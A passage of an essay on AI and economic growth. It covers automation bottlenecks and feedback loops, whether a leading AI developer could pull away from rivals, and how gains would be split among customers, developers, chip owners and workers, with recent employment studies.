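The figures in the right-hand column are too high, since they assume that a former accountant would be as good a nurse or electrician as the people already doing those jobs. But both columns rise steeply towards the bottom. Once machines are plentiful, making them better at tasks they already do adds almost nothing, while automating half of the remaining tasks at least doubles the ceiling. The speed of growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the last weak links disappear.

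Jones and Tonetti simulate this process for the US economy in a model where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at their average pace across American business since 1950, which is about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at their own tasks. Growth then rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their old trend. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

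If 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth in both versions eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower version, the economy looks the same for the next 75 years whether it is heading for that slowdown or for explosive growth, so nobody could use growth statistics to tell in time which was coming.

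The historical pace of automation behind the slower version is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks American firms had automated each year, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half that estimate, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Critics mostly dispute the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor discusses a version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth.

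### When output pays for more AI

Growth can also feed itself through investment. More capable AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for chips, data and research that make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that wider loops like this one could transform society even without superintelligence, though over five to twenty years instead of a few months.

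According to Trammell and Korinek, the most robust version of this argument relies on automating production. Today an investor who buys more machines soon needs more people to run them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Suppose that each year machines produce output worth half their cost, their owners reinvest 40 per cent of that output, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out. The stock of machines would then grow by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year, and output would grow with it, even without further invention. If the machines also became more productive each year, the growth rate would rise.

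Automating research without automating production does much less in the long run. Trammell and Korinek use a return to research effort of about a third for the whole economy. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating research then raises long-run technology growth from 0.33 to only 0.5 per cent a year, because production still needs people and the research machines are paid for out of output.

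In the short run, however, AI could greatly expand research. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The surge would fade if it stayed confined to research, but Trammell and Korinek think it might last long enough to produce machines that automate production.

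The usual objection to runaway growth is that natural resources are limited, since AI can't make more land. If output needs a fixed resource whose share of income stays constant, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the combined income share of labour and that resource. Capital now earns about a third of income, so if technology improves by 1 per cent a year, growth is about 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5 per cent. If machines replaced labour, and natural resources kept a 5 per cent share, growth would be 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 per cent. Resources could still become a hard limit if nothing else could substitute for them, but Trammell and Korinek consider that unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their share of income is below 5 per cent and not noticeably rising, and people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight.

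Incentives could also slow growth. A company that invents a better process profits from it only until someone invents a better one. If inventions arrived ever faster, each would earn money for less time, and at some point firms would stop paying for the research.

### Several weak loops at once

A feedback loop that would fade by itself can contribute to an acceleration if other loops support it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop through investment are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

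A made-up case with only two ingredients, software efficiency and the stock of chips, shows how the pieces fit together. Growth in either speeds up only if new additions rise by a larger percentage than the stock they add to. Suppose that

- 1 per cent better software raises the rate of software discovery by 0.8 per cent and, by earning more money, the rate at which firms add chips by 0.5 per cent;
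- 1 per cent more chips raises software discovery by 0.4 per cent and the rate of adding chips by 0.5 per cent.

If the stock of chips is fixed, a 10 per cent gain in software raises discovery by only 8 per cent, so software's growth rate falls. If software is fixed, 8 per cent more chips raises chip additions by only 4 per cent, so the growth rate of chips falls too. But if software improves by 10 per cent while the stock of chips grows by 8 per cent, discovery rises by 8 + 3.2 = 11.2 per cent and chip additions rise by 5 + 4 = 9 per cent. Discovery is then growing faster than software, and chip additions faster than the stock of chips, so the growth rates of software and chips both rise.

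Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, output becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 per cent automated. Ord's objection to such dates applies here too, because factories and chips take time to build. A milder reading is that growth could become extremely fast within a decade even if people still did 95 per cent of the work outside software research.

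This is decades sooner than in even the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model. The difference must be largely because Jones and Tonetti have a single process of automation for goods and ideas, so research can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues start with one kind of research already fully automated. They find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, which is what Jones and Tonetti doubt.

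The result also depends on software progress reaching other sectors. In the made-up case, if 1 per cent better software raised chip additions by only 0.1 per cent, because the improvements were narrow and earned little, the two loops could no longer sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list five further elasticities needed to judge whether the combined loops are strong enough. They find little direct evidence for one of these, the response of GDP to AI capability. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

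### What continual learning would change

Continual learning could remove some weak links by letting AI take over tasks that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. If learning on the job raised the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 95 per cent, the ceiling in the earlier table would rise from 10 to 20 with displaced workers idle, and from 100 to 400 if they moved to the remaining tasks. Making AI ten times better at the first 90 per cent would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

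Continual learning could also shorten the time it takes firms to put a capable AI model to use. In Jones and Tonetti's economic model, firms hand a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. Real firms first have to write down instructions, connect their records and reorganise the work. An AI model that learned by watching and doing would need less of this preparation.

Such learning would matter even more if new technology requires "learning by doing" as well as research, a possibility that Trammell and Korinek raise. Even a huge number of virtual Einsteins would then eventually run short of information about the real world. Trammell and Korinek suggest, much as Reed does, that further large advances may require capturing what people learn at work. AI progress would then depend on the size of the economy that supplies this experience, and could not get far ahead of it.

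Narrow progress in AI could also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from few examples and update their weights during deployment. Progress would then quickly broaden, which is a reason not to treat today's gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and office work as permanent.

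Some weak links would still remain. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and negotiating a delicate business deal. Better learning might help AI with the negotiation, but rewiring a building also requires a capable and affordable robot.

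### What the economy shows so far

Measured effects on output are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors. Nine out of ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

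These expectations are much closer to the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model than to the fast one, in which annual growth of 4.2 per cent instead of 2 would add nearly 7 per cent to output in three years. But the executives may be wrong, and the survey predates the models of autumn 2026. It also provides little evidence about companies that don't exist yet. One reason for the small effects may be weak links such as code review, which slowed at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

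Economists' estimates for the next decade also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who get 0.7 points by changing some of his assumptions. Even the higher figure would make growth faster than in the last few decades but not explosive.

GDP leaves out some of AI's benefits. Experiments by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that extra years of healthy life might matter more than faster growth. These benefits don't provide money to buy chips, so they add little to the investment loop.

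AI companies use revenue to buy chips, and that revenue is roughly tripling each year. This is strong evidence that the loop works within the AI industry, where better models bring in money to build the next ones. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because an industry can triple in size each year for years and still be a small part of GDP. The companies also pay for much of their research with investors' money, so their spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn later.

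Computing capacity has grown at a similar pace. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the total is growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months.

Basil Halperin, a co-author of the simulation that ends in an explosion, has also argued that AI could "run out of GDP", because spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. Suppose this spending starts at 1 per cent of GDP and doubles every year while the economy grows by 2 per cent. It reaches about 15 per cent of GDP after four years and about 29 per cent after five, more than the 20 per cent that Jones and Tonetti assume for all investment. Long before then, either AI has to make the economy grow much faster or spending on it has to grow more slowly. Cheaper chips would delay that point, since the same money would buy more computing power.

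Local opposition could bring the slowdown forward. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in early 2026, and *The Economist* counted $85 billion worth of cancellations over three years, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They argue that even minor obstacles to deploying models would reduce revenue, leaving less money for more computing power. If investment levelled off before the wider economy sped up, AI developers would have to get most of their further progress from better software, because their stock of chips would grow slowly.

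## Whether one developer could pull away from its rivals

When chips are scarce, a developer with better software than its rivals has an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on how many months the rivals are behind and how fast AI is improving.

### What a lead is worth

Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, so a developer six months ahead has algorithms about 1.7 times (3^0.5) as efficient as its rival's. If progress were five times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the old pace. The same lead would then make the developer's algorithms about 16 times (3^2.5) as efficient as its rival's.

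| Lead | Efficiency triples yearly | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 | 16 |

A rival can make up for a leader's 1.7-fold advantage by training with 1.7 times as much compute as the leader, but hardly any company could obtain 16 times as much. Ord therefore expects faster progress to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

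The table assumes that the lead in months stays the same. Whether it does depends on why progress speeds up. Suppose a developer's progress becomes five times as fast once its own models reach a certain level, and the leader reaches that level six months before its rival. During those six months, the gap grows from a factor of 1.7 to 16. It then stays at 16 because both developers are progressing at the same speed.

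Now suppose that both speed up on the same day, because the rival can buy or copy whatever made the leader faster. The efficiency gap stays at 1.7, but the lead shrinks from six months to about five weeks because the rival now covers that distance faster.

A runaway lead would require the leader's pace to keep rising. Ord expects the pace to peak and capability eventually to level off, which would give rivals time to catch up. They might not catch up completely, since an intelligence explosion could, he notes, stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it.

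### The case against a runaway lead

In November 2025, Patel asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, what would happen if copies of one model learned every job in the economy and pooled their knowledge. Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, but he didn't expect this. Programmers already used several models, much as companies use several kinds of database. He thought continual learning would give some models an advantage, but that no model would have one in every industry, country and type of customer at once.

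A few weeks later, Patel also argued against a runaway lead, for different reasons. He accepted that a developer that suddenly solved continual learning completely would win, but he expected progress to come in stages. He compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed how powerful this could be, and developers have been improving it ever since. Patel expected a laboratory to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and thought learning as good as a person's might take another five to ten years. He expected rivals to learn how the early version worked by using it, then copy it and improve it slightly.

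He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of a consulting agent would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others had missed. If capability rises with experience to the power 0.2, as in the earlier illustrations, a developer with twice its rival's experience would have a model only 15 per cent more capable. At the usual pace, efficiency improves by 15 per cent in about six and a half weeks. A reader who replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought some jobs offered much more to learn, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would find something new.

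Patel also pointed out that the top three laboratories kept changing places every month or so, even though two earlier flywheels, synthetic data and chat users' engagement, were supposed to give the leader a lasting advantage. He wasn't sure why, but suggested staff poaching, rumours and reverse engineering as possible causes.

Continual learning might still arrive suddenly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thought that AI might lack it only until someone discovers a trick, as happened with reasoning models. Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi includes the comment, estimates that reasoning models took about four months to develop once it was clear that the idea worked. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek released one in January 2025.

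A four-month head start amounts to a factor of only 1.4 at the usual pace of progress, but 6.2 if progress is five times as fast. Kokotajlo expected automated research to bring about continual learning sooner, so that breakthrough might come just when a few months' lead mattered most. Rivals could still fall less far behind if their own AI helped them copy it faster.

### Why being ahead could matter more later

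By August 2026, Patel was predicting on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the returns to being ahead would accelerate once models learned from deployment. Customers would also find it harder to leave. At present, Patel can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. But once a model had spent months learning how a company works, changing supplier would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one who needed training. Developers could then charge much more. Amodei had compared AI developers to cloud providers, which earn high margins on services that differ little. Patel replied that cloud providers can do this because moving between them is slow and expensive, whereas switching between AI models costs nothing.

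Companies would try to avoid this lock-in, but they might accept it to get the subsidies and better models that Patel expects developers to offer in exchange for data.

These predictions are more consistent with Patel's December argument than they seem. In December he was discussing whether the first developer to make progress on continual learning would pull far ahead of the others, and in August how companies would compete once models could learn. Rivals can copy a method without acquiring the experience a model has gained working for its customers. Lock-in also protects every developer that has customers. If three developers each had a third of the market and nobody could switch, all three could raise prices without any of them pulling ahead.

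Patel's two positions conflict over capability. In August, he expected the leading model to get smarter through use, but he didn't explain why diminishing returns would no longer limit the effect. The positions can be reconciled only if the lead eventually stops growing, for example after widening from three months to five.

His December essay also gives a reason to doubt that lock-in would be strong. He expected a human-level AI to be far easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it could read all the company's messages and files in minutes and absorb the skills of the company's other AI workers. A replacement model could do the same with its predecessor's records. Lock-in would be much stronger if the old supplier kept those records, or if the old model had learned things that nobody could extract from its weights. Customers who want to be able to switch may therefore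 need contracts that give them full records of the model's work.

The earlier releases that Patel predicts would help followers. A developer with a slightly worse model could release it first and start learning from deployment while the leader was still testing. The leader could protect its research advantage by keeping its best model private, but it would then miss out on experience from deployment. Releasing the model early would provide that experience but also let rivals study the model.

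### Who could afford private weights

Separate weights for each company would be expensive if too few streams of text shared each set. To produce the next token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, which takes about as long for one stream as for a thousand. Processing many streams together, known as batching, divides that time among them.

A company with 800 employees, each keeping three agents running, could reach the roughly 2,400 streams that Patel estimated for DeepSeek V3 and run its own version of the model at close to the normal cost. A company with 80 such employees would have only 240 streams. Its chips would spend just as long reading the weights but produce a tenth as much text, so each token would cost about ten times as much.

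Large organisations would therefore be the first to get private, continually updated models and the first to face lock-in. Small companies would have to pay more, share a model with others or rely on notes. But the cost difference would mostly disappear if small modules such as LoRA adapters could hold what each model learned, because customers with different modules can share the main weights.

Batching separates developers less than it separates customers, since even a small developer can find 2,400 streams for a model that all its users share. Training costs favour large developers more than batching does. A $5 billion training run takes 6 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $80 billion, but half for one that earns $10 billion.

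### What rivals can copy, and what they can't

Staff who leave a laboratory take their knowledge with them. Dylan Patel, an analyst who co-interviewed Nadella, said that Anthropic had hired Google's entire Blueshift reasoning team and that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on talent. Published papers spread methods at less expense than hiring, as DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model did.

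Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract what made it so capable. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told the magazine that he thought the leading developers' protection from competition was shrinking.

Open weights make copying even easier, because anyone can download a finished model and train it further. Nadella thought model developers might suffer a "winner's curse", doing the hard and expensive work only for a copy to turn it into a commodity. A company with good data could then train an open model for its own purposes. Customers can also divide their work among suppliers. One setting in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot automatically chooses a model for each task, so a developer with a slightly better model may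 win only some of a customer's work.

If a leading developer keeps its best model private, rivals can't train their own models on its answers. The model could also do research that few people ever see. The reader who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued that no laboratory had pulled away because progress had come mostly from data and compute available to all of them. The reader wondered whether this would change once AI was as good as a typical human researcher at improving algorithms. It could, because AI systems that do research don't change jobs or chat about their work at conferences. A laboratory might keep a method secret for much longer if only a handful of employees understood it.

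Rivals can't copy chips either. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. Commitments this large separate both companies from small developers, but Anthropic's are about 1.2 times OpenAI's, which gives neither a decisive advantage.

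A shortage of chips can help the leader's rivals. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand for Claude Opus 4.6. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes how the service got worse and usage limits tightened, so developers moved back to OpenAI. While chips are this scarce, the developer with the best model can't serve everyone, and its rivals keep gaining experience from the customers it turns away.

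In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes usage data as an advantage for the company. But she gives no figure for how much the data improves models, and OpenAI's rivals have usage data too.

### Leads at the top in 2026

Public rankings show no developer pulling away. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by the summer of 2026, with a typical model staying on top for about seven weeks.

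The 17 changes make competition between companies look fiercer than it was, because a company's new model can overtake its own older one. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest score in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro beat it in April. OpenAI therefore seems to have led for about three months with two models. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024, according to ProPakistani. But Epoch's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from about 156 to 167, so the one-point difference doesn't reliably show which model was better.

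By late November, the best public models from the two companies were level at about 174, according to Parekh. If the scores are comparable, the top score had risen 13 points in about five months, or roughly 31 points a year, compared with the pace of about 15 points a year since April 2024 that Epoch AI had measured earlier. The pace had therefore roughly doubled without opening a gap between the two companies. This is good evidence that acceleration does not automatically favour one developer, although a doubling is much less than the fivefold speedup in the earlier example.

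Unreleased models could hide a larger lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about four months before the public did. Parekh estimates from an OpenAI chart that one of the company's unreleased models has a log-perplexity of about 0.73, compared with 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. OpenAI's figure has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so the difference is roughly ten weeks of progress. Errors in reading the chart could easily change this estimate by several weeks. Each laboratory measures perplexity on its own data, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI's private model is ahead of Anthropic's.

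### How far behind the followers are

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May, slightly more than the three months in an earlier comparison. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points, but at 30 points a year it is a gap of 10. Open-weight developers would then have to halve their lag to two months to keep the gap at 5 points.

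The size of the lag also depends on how analysts measure it. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. The lag varies by skill too. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

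Rivals are further behind than public releases suggest, because developers use their models privately before releasing them. Suppose an open model matches Mythos four months after Mythos's public release. Anthropic's researchers would by then have been using Mythos for eight months, four of them before its release. At the usual pace of progress, efficiency improves by a factor of about 2 in eight months, but at five times that pace it would improve by a factor of about 39. A four-month lag behind public models is therefore weak evidence that rivals could keep up with a laboratory that had automated its research in secret.

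A developer can take some of the leader's customers without matching its best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. This limits what a leader can charge for ordinary work, though customers may still pay a great deal for the hardest tasks.

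### What customers did

Revenue gives a different picture from capability scores because it shows how quickly customers can move. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year, out of about $30 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI together. By August 2026, the figures were $65 billion and $105 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's share of the total had risen from 30 to 62 per cent in about eight months.

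Part of the difference comes from accounting. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that counting only Anthropic's share would lower the company's revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. With that adjustment, Anthropic would still have been about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

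The change of leader is evidence against a strong deployment loop so far. OpenAI started the year with more than twice Anthropic's revenue and, if revenue roughly tracks usage, had more experience to learn from, but Anthropic still overtook it. Anthropic's lead doesn't look runaway either. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 but grew by only about 25% between the end of July and the end of October, to $81 billion. Parekh reports that OpenAI's revenue is heading towards $70 billion, which would make the two companies much closer than in August.

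Both companies still have far more revenue than most other specialised AI developers. According to Epoch AI, every other dedicated model developer was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025. The comparison leaves out Google, which earns most of its money from other products. So a small group of developers can pull away from the rest of the industry while continuing to overtake one another.

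Members of that group still make money on each sale despite competing with one another. Dylan Patel said in the interview with Nadella that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from well below 40 per cent to more than 60 per cent during 2025. But the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins fall.

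Customer lock-in would give them longer. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic still needs to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers work. Models in 2026 mostly store what they learn about a customer as text, which another company's model can read. The first real test of Patel's prediction about lock-in will come when a customer wants to leave a developer whose model has stored its experience with that customer in its weights.

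## How the gains would be divided among owners, workers, users and countries

A developer that can stop its customers from leaving can keep more of the value its model creates. The rest goes to its customers, the owners of scarce inputs such as chips, or workers whose skills have become more valuable.

### Dividing the value of one job

Suppose a customer values a contract review at $100, and a model can do it with $10 worth of chip time. That leaves a gain of $90 to divide. If two developers have equally good models and chips are plentiful, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $10. The customer then keeps almost all of the $90.

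A developer with a better model can keep some of the gain. Suppose its review is worth $100 to a customer, a rival's is worth $80, and each costs $10 to produce. The customer would gain $70 by buying from the rival at cost, so the leader can charge up to $30 and make a profit of $20.

Now suppose the models are equally good again, but there is only enough chip time for 1,000 reviews a day. A thousand customers value a review at $100, and another thousand value it at $60. The developers bid against one another for chips until a review costs $60 and the second thousand customers drop out. The remaining customers each get a review worth $40 more to them than they pay. Reviews cost $50 more than before, but the chip owners get the whole increase and the developers get nothing extra.

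| Situation | Price | Customer keeps | Developer keeps | Chip owners' extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, plentiful chips | $10 | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| One better model, plentiful chips | $30 | $70 | $20 | $0 |
| Equal models, scarce chips | $60 | $40 | $0 | $50 |

Some of the customer's gain may come out of someone's wages. If the customer used to pay a paralegal $100 for the review and now pays $10, and the paralegal uses the time for other work that pays $80, the customer saves $90 and the paralegal loses $20. Their combined gain is $70.

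### What users get

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American chatbot users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would want $124.50, or about $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. Consumers worldwide paid the main developers an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, about a twelfth as much. An earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the benefit to American users in 2024 at $97 billion and the developers' American revenue at roughly $7 billion.

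A minority of users account for most of this value. Half of all users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. If every user valued chatbots at $11 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year, close to what consumers pay. The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up chatbots.

The comparison leaves out what businesses pay, which matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI together earn over $100 billion a year. Nobody has similarly estimated how much their business customers gain. For consumers, competition probably explains much of the gap between value and price. The survey asked about losing every chatbot, but someone who loses only one can switch to another. If switching were hard, developers could charge users a much larger share of the $124.50.

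### What chip owners get

In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel expects better models to make chips more expensive, because the same chip earns more when it runs a smarter model. If one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could do a software engineer's work, he calculates that at current salaries it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the market price when he wrote. An employer would then pay as much for the AI as for a person, and the chip's owner would collect the entire gain.

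Patel notes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while a leading laboratory's compute only triples. If both trends continued, each chip would have to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue every year. A laboratory could achieve part of that increase by using more of its chips to serve customers, but that would leave fewer for research and training. It could also raise its profit margins, though Patel doubts they could reach the mid-90s per cent required. He concludes that chips will probably become more expensive. Short-term rental prices had already risen by more than 40 per cent since February, and Google was reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the short-term price for 110,000 chips.

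The first such chip could earn the $250,000, but ten million of them would probably earn less each. Employers would give the extra engineers less valuable projects, and the least valuable project still worth doing would set the rent, just as the $60 customers set the price of a contract review. Patel replies that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, but he accepts that such a large and sudden increase might be different.

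More efficient models would also weaken the chip owners' position. In the contract example, if each review needed less than half as much chip time, there would be enough for all 2,000 customers and the price would fall back towards cost. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models, but that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match what those models can do today. The shortage may therefore limit users' early access to the best models more than their eventual access to any particular ability.

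Patel's argument is most convincing for the next few years, because chip production can't expand quickly. He attributes part of the yearly tripling to AI taking manufacturing capacity away from other devices, and that source will start to run out by the end of 2027. He expects compute to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. Chip owners could still do well then, if people bought enough compute to make up for the lower price. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, while the share of GDP that people spent on computers rose.

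Leases complicate the division between chip owners and developers. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, says that about a third of the compute coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic, though other companies may build it and rent it to them. A developer that signed a long lease at a fixed price before a shortage keeps the gain that would otherwise go to the chips' owner.

### When automation raises wages

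Automation can raise wages while lowering workers' share of income. This can happen in the earlier example of an economy with two equally important tasks, where machines can do only the first. The economy starts with one worker in each task, and each machine does as much work as a person. Workers can divide their time between the tasks as they like, and each worker or machine earns what an extra one would add to output.

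The table shows pay as a multiple of its level before the machines, followed by workers' share of all income. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks.

| Number of machines | Tasks hard to substitute (σ = ½) | Tasks easy to substitute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (100%) | 1.0 (100%) |
| 1 | 1.0 (67%) | 1.0 (67%) |
| 10 | 2.8 (83%) | 1.6 (31%) |
| 100 | 3.8 (98%) | 4.0 (12%) |

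With 100 machines, pay roughly quadruples whether the two tasks are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, nearly all spending shifts to the second task, which only workers can do, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If they are easy to substitute, people buy much more of what machines make, and most of the income goes to the machines' owners.

If the 100 machines then learned to do the second task just as well, pay would fall back to 1.0 in both cases. Workers would receive about 2 per cent of all income, even though the economy would produce more than ever. So pay can rise for years as machines take over more of the work, then fall sharply when they learn the last part.

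The example assumes workers can change tasks freely, which improves their outcome. A translator who can't retrain as a nurse could lose most of their income long before machines can do nursing.

### Models that learn from the people doing the job

Continual learning could make that fall in pay happen sooner. Experienced workers earn more partly because their skills take years to acquire and each new employee has to learn them from scratch. Patel points out that a developer pays to teach a model a skill once and can then spread the cost over all its users. An insurance adjuster who regularly corrects a model's mistakes may therefore be training a competitor without being paid extra for it.

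One adjuster could do little about this. If a thousand adjusters would teach the model much the same lessons, the developer loses almost nothing when one refuses. Adjusters who negotiated as a group could ask for payment for their data or a share of the savings. Some experienced workers might also earn more for a while, because companies would need them to teach the models. This would last longer in jobs where new situations keep coming up, since a model that has learned a routine job needs few further lessons.

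### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American firms. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper rates occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and compares employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

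They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent by June 2026, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

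Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge people can write down, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. One would expect this if models have learned from text but not from working. If continual learning succeeded, experienced workers might lose that protection, and older workers should then start to lose ground too.

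The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, responding to an earlier version, attributes it to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they control for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates. But their own checks also show that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the difference is smaller in national surveys.

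*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay in Denmark. The study linked surveys of chatbot use among 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official employment records. Workers who adopted chatbots saw no change in average earnings or hours compared with similar workers who didn't, and the data rule out an effect on earnings of more than 2 per cent. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations, but the study found that firms adopting AI were not driving the decline.

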